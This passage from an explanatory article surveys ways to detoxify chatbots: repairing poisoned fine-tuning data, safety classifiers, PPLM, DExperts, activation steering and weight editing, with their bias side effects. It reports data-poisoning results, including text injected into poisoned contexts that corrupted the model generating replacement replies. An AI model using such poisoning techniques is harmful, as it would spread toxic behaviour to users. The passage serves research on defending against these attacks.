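| Suspect replies replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Suspect replies replaced, then DPO | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Deleting the suspect examples left the chatbot several times as toxic as it would have been without the poisoning. Replacing the replies brought toxicity below that level, and DPO reduced it further. Most of the benefit depended on the replacements. When the researchers applied DPO without first fine-tuning the chatbot on the replacement replies, it still gave toxic replies to 30.9% of contexts in the second set.

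The fixed apology worked about as well as the empathetic replies, with final rates of 0.2% and 3.0%, but the empathetic ones fitted the conversation better in most comparisons. This suggests that a chatbot doesn't have to be evasive to be safe, as long as something can write a suitable reply for each context.

The full procedure roughly doubled the training time, from 1.22 to 2.49 hours on two A100 graphics processors. It also made the chatbot somewhat worse at predicting human replies. Perplexity rose from 4.27 after training on polite conversations alone to 6.22 with the offensive examples.

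### Evidence about inherited toxicity in Optimus

In the first row of the table, the fine-tuning data contained only polite conversations, yet the chatbot gave toxic replies in 8.8% and 13.1% of toxic contexts. In non-toxic contexts, the rate was close to zero. Cheruvu and colleagues attribute the toxic replies to the original model. A BlenderBot with 400 million weights, also fine-tuned on polite conversations, gave toxic replies at rates of 4.6% and 13.1%.

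Data that had been poisoned and then repaired produced a safer chatbot than clean data did. Applying Optimus to the clean conversations reduced the Llama 2 chatbot's toxic replies only to 6.7% and 6.4%, compared with 1.2% and 3.2% for the repaired data. For BlenderBot, fine-tuning on repaired data reduced the rates to 0% and 0.1%, even without DPO. The repaired data most likely worked better because it contained thousands of hostile messages with good answers, while the clean data contained almost none. This result is the strongest support here for Xu and colleagues' argument that a model needs to see abuse to learn how to answer it.

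The evidence has weaknesses. The toxic contexts in the test came from the same datasets as those in training, so the test doesn't show how the chatbots would handle unfamiliar kinds of abuse. The classifier that judged the replies caught only about 60% of toxic ones in its own evaluation, so the true rates are probably higher. Llama 2 Chat had also been through safety training, and some of its toxic replies may come from losing the effects of that training rather than from a tendency that polite fine-tuning failed to remove.

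### When the classifier misses a kind of harm

Most of these methods rely on a classifier to decide which replies are bad, so types of harm that the classifier misses may stay in the training data for the model to imitate. Xu and colleagues used a safety classifier that scored about 91 out of 100 at detecting offensive single messages, but only 61 on conversations from their adversarial collection. A classifier they trained on that collection raised the score to 81. They did not use this better classifier to build a baked-in model, though such a model might have done better in the adversarial test.

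The classifier makes mistakes, and the model also learned only part of what the classifier could detect. People accepted 87.2% of BST 2.7B's replies when the researchers used the weaker classifier to check messages during the chat, compared with 75.6% when they used it only to prepare the training data.

Cheruvu and colleagues tested this dependence more thoroughly. Perspective API detected 84% of the replies in their data that agreed with a toxic message, but only 20% of those that overlooked a user at risk. When Optimus used Perspective, the finished chatbot gave toxic replies in 3% of the contexts that tested agreement and 19% of those that tested risk. The risk figure was 32% when the suspect replies were replaced without using DPO, so DPO did reduce some harm that the classifier had missed.

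The researchers then weakened their own classifier so that it caught only 15% of one kind of harm at a time. They conclude that Optimus can tolerate even this much bias, but their results support this only for biased opinions and overlooked risks. For those, the chatbot's overall rate of toxic replies stayed close to or below the 13.1% of a chatbot trained on clean data. When the classifier caught only 15% of the replies that agreed with toxic messages, the overall rate was 46%, and it was still 28.3% when the classifier caught 45% of them. Agreement was the most common kind of harm in that dataset, so more bad examples got through. Polite-sounding replies can also easily hide it.

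Attackers can also target the replacement replies. In one test, Cheruvu and colleagues added text to the poisoned contexts that caused the model writing the replacements to produce toxic ones about 11% of the time. Optimus then treated these as the preferred replies, and the chatbot gave toxic replies in 17.3% of toxic contexts. This rate was much lower than the 50.1% without a defence, but higher than after training on clean data. Before training, it would be sensible to check the replacements with a different classifier or have people read a sample of them.

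## Checking or steering replies and editing the weights

Better fine-tuning examples make harmful replies rarer, but the model can still produce them. A developer can also check each reply before the user sees it, steer the model's computation while it generates the reply, or edit the weights. Checking and steering leave the weights unchanged, so the tendencies inherited from pretraining remain, whereas editing is meant to remove them.

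### A safety classifier around the chatbot

In a two-stage system, a safety classifier reads both the user's message and the model's draft reply. If it flags either, the system sends a safe substitute instead of the draft. Xu and colleagues tried a noncommittal apology and the same kind of subject change as in their baked-in models. The substitute becomes part of the context, so the model can carry on naturally if the user takes up the new topic.

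Several classifiers were added to BST 2.7B, and the adversarial test was repeated with 180 conversations. The standard classifier was trained mostly on single messages, while another was also trained on conversations in which people provoked bots. A topic classifier flagged politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex or relationships, whether or not the message was offensive.

| Classifier | Acceptable replies in the adversarial test | Judges who preferred it to plain BST 2.7B | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
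|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Topic | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Standard | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Standard and topic | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Adversarially trained and topic | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

The standard classifier cut the odds of an unacceptable reply by a factor of about 6, and the adversarially trained one by a factor of about 14. The second figure is probably a best case, because that classifier's training conversations came from the same collection effort as the test. Adding the topic classifier to the adversarially trained one reduced unacceptable replies from 10 to 6 out of 180, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges assessed only safety, so a reply that changed the subject could pass even if the user needed a real answer.

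Most of these systems were about as engaging as the original. Only the topic classifier alone, which scored 37%, differed from an even split by more than chance would explain. The standard and topic classifiers together changed the subject just as often but scored 50%, and Xu and colleagues could not explain the difference.

If subject changes occurred independently at a rate of 8.0% per reply, 44% of conversations with seven replies would contain at least one. At 0.3%, the figure would be 2%. The adversarially trained classifier therefore interrupted far less often, and it protected the model better. A topic classifier that avoids medical advice would also be useless in a health chatbot.

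The classifier's main weakness is that it is a separate program. The chatbot runs without it, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, perhaps to save memory. They then have plain BST 2.7B, whose replies are acceptable 55.0% of the time. A two-stage system suits a company that runs the chatbot on its own servers, though BlenderBot 3's public release showed that some bad replies get through even then.

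### Choosing among several drafts

The program can have the model generate another draft instead of changing the subject. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a model with 1.4 billion weights pretrained on C4. The program drew up to four continuations and stopped when a classifier gave one a toxicity score below 0.01. If none scored that low, it kept the one with the lowest score.

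The chance that at least one of 25 final continuations was toxic fell from 44% to 5% for non-toxic openings and from 87% to 31% for toxic openings.

A perfect classifier should have done even better on the non-toxic openings. If every draft were equally likely to be toxic, 44% would correspond to a risk of about 2.3% per draft, and four toxic drafts in a row would almost never happen. Much of the remaining toxicity must therefore come from text that the filtering classifier accepted but Perspective rated toxic, or from openings after which nearly every draft is toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the second problem with GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Their filter had ten drafts to choose from but still did poorly on toxic openings, because GPT-2 rarely wrote a harmless continuation.

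### Steering with a classifier

PPLM, short for "plug and play language models", intervenes before the model has chosen a word. It uses a small classifier that estimates toxicity from the model's internal numbers. Before each token, it adjusts those numbers in the direction that most reduces the estimate. In simplified form, each adjustment is:

$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\,\nabla_H\Big[\log p(\text{non-toxic} \mid H) - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_0)\Big]$$

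Here *H* is the set of internal numbers for the text so far, *p<sub>H</sub>* gives the next-token probabilities computed from them, and *p*<sub>0</sub> gives the original probabilities. The constant *η* sets the step size. The KL term, weighted by *κ*, discourages large departures from what the model would have written. PPLM repeats the adjustment several times for every token and then discards the changes, so the weights stay the same.

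In Gehman and colleagues' comparison, PPLM gave some of the best results. It cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 48% to 17% for non-toxic openings and from 88% to 49% for toxic ones. But it took about 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

The comparison also favoured PPLM. Because PPLM was so slow, the researchers drew only 10 continuations per opening instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce something toxic. If all non-toxic openings carried the same risk, plain GPT-2 would have scored about 23% with 10 draws. Openings differ in risk, so GPT-2's actual score with 10 draws would be between 23% and 48%. PPLM's benefit was therefore smaller than it looks.

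Later results vary widely. Welbl and colleagues found that PPLM reduced the figure for non-toxic openings from 44% to 25%. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that it barely changed the figure for GPT-2 Large, from 52.0% to 51.8%. They retrained the classifier for this larger model and chose the settings using only twenty openings, so the method may need careful tuning for each model.

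### Steering with two smaller models

Liu and colleagues' own method, DExperts, steers with two guide models, one fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and the other on toxic ones. LOT, the training method of Khalatbari and colleagues, uses a similar pair, but DExperts consults its guides every time the chatbot writes a token. If **z** is the original model's list of scores for the next token, and **z**<sup>+</sup> and **z**<sup>−</sup> are the scores from the non-toxic and toxic guides, the new probabilities are:

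$$\tilde{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{z} + \alpha(\mathbf{z}^{+} - \mathbf{z}^{-})\big), \qquad \tilde{p}(w) \;\propto\; p(w)\left(\frac{p^{+}(w)}{p^{-}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and *α* sets the strength of the steering. The second form shows that DExperts multiplies each word's probability by a ratio, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

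Take the invented model that continues "You are so" with "stupid", "dull" or "kind", and suppose the guides give the probabilities below.

| | "stupid" | "dull" | "kind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Non-toxic guide | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Toxic guide | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Ratio of the guides | 0.17 | 0.80 | 4.67 |
| Result with *α* = 1 | 3.4% | 9.9% | 86.7% |
| Result with *α* = 2 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 97.9% |

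For "stupid" with *α* = 1, the product is 0.40 × 0.17, or about 0.067. The other two products are 0.192 and 1.68, and dividing each of the three by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. DExperts also makes "dull" less likely, although the word isn't on any list of insults. It can do this only where the two guides assign different probabilities. If neither guide had learned that a remark was hurtful, the ratio would be close to 1 and DExperts would do little to make the remark less likely.

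Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic openings with *α* = 2. They measured the output's perplexity with a larger version of GPT-2, as a rough guide to fluency (lower is better).

| Method | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity of output | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM (1,000 openings) | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.09 |
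| DExperts, toxic guide only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small guides | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large guides | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |

The contrast between the guides matters more than either guide alone. When the non-toxic guide wrote the text by itself, 46.4% of openings still led to a toxic continuation. Even guides trained for roughly three minutes on about 650 comments each reduced toxicity substantially.

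DExperts needs only the original model's output probabilities, so it can steer a model whose weights are secret. With access to just the 100 most likely tokens at each step, it reduced the figure for the smallest version of GPT-3 from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Human raters saw a smaller difference. In direct comparisons, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only ten percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. This is unsurprising because two random continuations of a harmless opening are usually both harmless.

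### Shifting the internal activations

Activation steering is much cheaper than consulting extra models. Lee and colleagues' subtraction of a toxic direction from GPT-2's residual stream is a simple example. The general form is:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\, g(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here **h** is the list of internal numbers, or activations, at some layer, and **d** is a toxic direction, often the average difference between the model's activations on toxic and neutral text. As in DExperts, *α* sets the strength of the shift. In the simplest version, *g* is always 1, so every token gets the same shift.

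A constant shift also disturbs text that needs no correction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the shift to the context, so it changes harmless text less. At any given level of toxicity, this gave lower perplexity and higher scores on the MMLU knowledge test than constant steering.

*GAPS* (2026) controls the shift separately for each dimension of the activations. This preserved considerably more of the MMLU score at the same toxicity with Gemma 3 4B, but all the methods did about equally well on MMLU with Qwen3 1.7B.

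Other researchers calculate the shift differently. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses a standard technique from control engineering, the kind a thermostat might use to keep a room near its target temperature. The method reduced toxicity more than those it was compared with, but its MMLU scores were slightly lower than some of theirs.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) groups activations into clusters and computes how to move them from toxic clusters to neutral ones. On 1,000 openings, toxicity was up to 43% lower than with an earlier method that fits a single mapping, with no measured loss of general ability. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a single direction is too simple a description of toxicity.

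The largest reductions in toxic outputs come from *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), whose method reduced them by a factor of 30 to 50 compared with the unsteered models. Most of the alternatives reduced them by a factor of 8 to 10. One alternative also reduced toxicity consistently but more often caused large increases in perplexity, especially in small models.

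These large reduction factors depend on automatic classifiers and on continuations of short openings. If 5% of outputs are toxic at first, a tenfold reduction leaves 0.5% and a fiftyfold reduction leaves 0.1%. At such low rates, the classifier's mistakes may outnumber the toxic texts. Perplexity and MMLU are also weak measures of whether a steered chatbot is still pleasant to talk to.

### Subtracting what toxic text teaches

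Editing the weights adds nothing to the cost of a reply. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, found a surprisingly simple way to do it. They deliberately fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, recorded how every weight changed, and then moved the original model's weights in the opposite direction:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\tau$$

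The list of weight changes, *τ*, is a task vector. If toxic fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, subtracting half of that change (*λ* = 0.5) from the original weight gives 0.46. The researchers chose *λ* by testing different values on separate data.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
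| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtraction cut toxic outputs by a factor of six and did little harm to ordinary prediction. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Subtraction's advantage over fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is less certain, because the difference is 8 toxic outputs versus 18 in a sample of 1,000.

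*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that simple subtraction could not effectively reduce toxicity in a larger model, Llama 2 7B, without harming other abilities. Fine-tuning on toxic text also teaches things unrelated to toxicity, and subtraction removes those too. The paper's method compares the toxic vector with seven others, from models fine-tuned on material such as physics books and instructions, and subtracts only what is unique to the toxic one. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

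### Projecting out toxic directions

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) describe a more targeted edit, called ProFS, in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*. They run pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and record the difference in its internal numbers for each pair. They remove the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic sentence, because that direction represents common words and basic grammar. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to find the few directions that account for most of what is left.

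In GPT-2 medium, the top two directions corresponded to swear words and insults. The next two concerned subjects such as politics, so the researchers left them alone. For the directions **u**<sub>1</sub> to **u**<sub>k</sub>, each of length 1, the edit is:

$$W' = (I - P)\,W, \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{u}_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\top}$$

The matrix *W* holds a layer's value vectors, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The edit removes the part of each value vector that points along a toxic direction. For example, if the only toxic direction is (1, 0), the value vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). The layer's neurons can then no longer push the residual stream along that direction, however active they are.

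Editing only layers 11 and up of GPT-2, using 500 pairs, cut its average toxicity on difficult openings from 48.0% to 26.8% and raised its perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. When the edit did not protect the common-word direction, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity reached 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

In the same comparison, DPO reached 36.3% and DExperts 13.9%, though DExperts made the text less fluent. DPO would probably do better with more data, since Uppaal and colleagues used 2,000 preference pairs and Lee and colleagues saw improvement up to about 6,000.

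ProFS is also robust to mislabeled pairs. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic sentences in a pair changes the difference **t** to −**t**, but the calculation uses **t** only through the product **tt**<sup>⊤</sup>, which is the same for both. The edited model's toxicity barely changed even when half of the pairs were mislabeled.

The edit changes only the feed-forward layers in the upper part of the network, so attention steps and earlier layers can still add output along the toxic directions. Duan and colleagues found that these directions are nearly the same in several layers.

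### Unlearning

Targeted unlearning is meant to make a model forget particular material. The most direct method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse so that toxic text becomes less probable. When Ilharco and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Large, none of the model's outputs counted as toxic, but its perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 10 billion, which made it useless. This can happen because the ordinary loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it for toxic text long after the model has lost its other abilities.

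More careful methods change only selected parts of the network. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) presents DINM, which can edit a model using a single example. Its results varied considerably across edits with three different examples, so a developer would need to try several and test each edited model.

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested such edits across several models, methods and languages. The edits worked reliably only for certain models and languages, with carefully chosen settings and only a few kinds of harm. In some apparent successes, which the paper calls "pseudo-detoxification", the model produced broken text that a classifier rated as safe. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence that an edit worked unless someone also checks that the replies make sense.

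Precise removal may be harder still in purely pretrained models, where Orgad and colleagues' pruning also damaged general ability.

### Comparing the methods

The last column of this table is inferred from how each method works, because the studies above mostly evaluate only the steered or edited model.

| Method | Effect on the weights | Cost per reply | Measured side effects | Likely effect of later fine-tuning |
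|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | None | Classifier reads the message and the draft | No clear loss of engagement without the topic classifier | Classifier still works, but may miss new kinds of reply |
| PPLM | None | 70 to 270 times the writing time | Output perplexity from 25.5 to 32.6 | Its small classifier may need retraining |
| DExperts | None | 2 to 4 times the writing time | Output perplexity from 25.5 to 32.4 (large guides) | Guides still work |
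| Activation steering | None | Almost nothing | From negligible to large jumps in perplexity | Direction may need recalculating |
| Task-vector subtraction | Small shift throughout | Nothing | Perplexity from 16.4 to 16.9 | Training may reverse the shift |
| Projection (ProFS) | Toxic directions missing from some layers | Nothing | Perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5 | Training may restore them or use other routes |

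The perplexity figures come from different models and texts, so they are comparable only within a row, except for PPLM and DExperts.

An advantage of editing the weights over using classifiers or steering is that anyone who downloads the model also gets the edit. It is uncertain whether the edit would survive further fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from safety training. In two of the models that Hawkins and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset undid most of the reduction in toxicity. An edit that removes a direction might last longer than training that leaves it in place, but ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight that was edited.

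A team can avoid part of this problem by fine-tuning on its polite conversations first and then calculating the edit or steering direction from the fine-tuned model. ProFS needs only a few hundred sentence pairs, so it is easy to repeat. Steering directions may also still work after moderate fine-tuning, since Marks and colleagues note that pretrained and fine-tuned models share many internal features.

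### Harmless text by and about minority groups

Nearly all of these methods learn what to avoid from text that people or classifiers labelled as toxic, and those labels contain a systematic error. Xu, Pathak and colleagues describe two causes. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Also, because so many toxic comments attack minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic examples. A classifier or guide model can then learn to treat the dialect or these words as signs of toxicity.

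Civil Comments, a large collection of labeled online comments, supplied the training data for DExperts' guides, Ilharco and colleagues' toxic task vector, and Welbl and colleagues' output filter.

To measure the effect, Xu, Pathak and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 medium in several ways and tested how well it predicted harmless tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so that loss rose about twice as much on the second group (1.46 against 0.74).

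Stronger steering widened the gap with GeDi, another method that uses a smaller model as a guide. With steering off, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, it was nearly 400 times as high.

Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared detoxified and ordinary continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but the continuations of African American English were consistently worse in fluency, style and relevance. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject. The methods had learned from news-site comments but were tested on tweets, which probably caused some of the general loss of quality but doesn't easily explain why quality fell more for one dialect.

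As a result, a chatbot user could have to change how they speak to get a sensible answer. Xu, Pathak and colleagues also cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Welbl and colleagues found similar losses in models pretrained on filtered text. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but filtering out toxic documents raised the loss more on sentences about women. Filtering also raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans. These results show the effect of biased labels when they are used to select training data, so they are only indirect evidence about steering.

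When they filtered outputs instead, the loss rose by a similar small amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13. This looks reassuring, but they proved that the measure can hide severe bias. If a filter accepts at least a fraction *ε* of the drafts, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens can rise by at most:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln \varepsilon$$

With an acceptance rate of one in 100 and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is only 0.046. A filter could therefore block almost everything about one group while barely affecting the average loss.

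Automatic scores can also overstate toxicity. Human raters agreed that Welbl and colleagues' methods reduced toxicity, but after the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that Perspective rated as toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering that score would increasingly remove harmless mentions of gay people.
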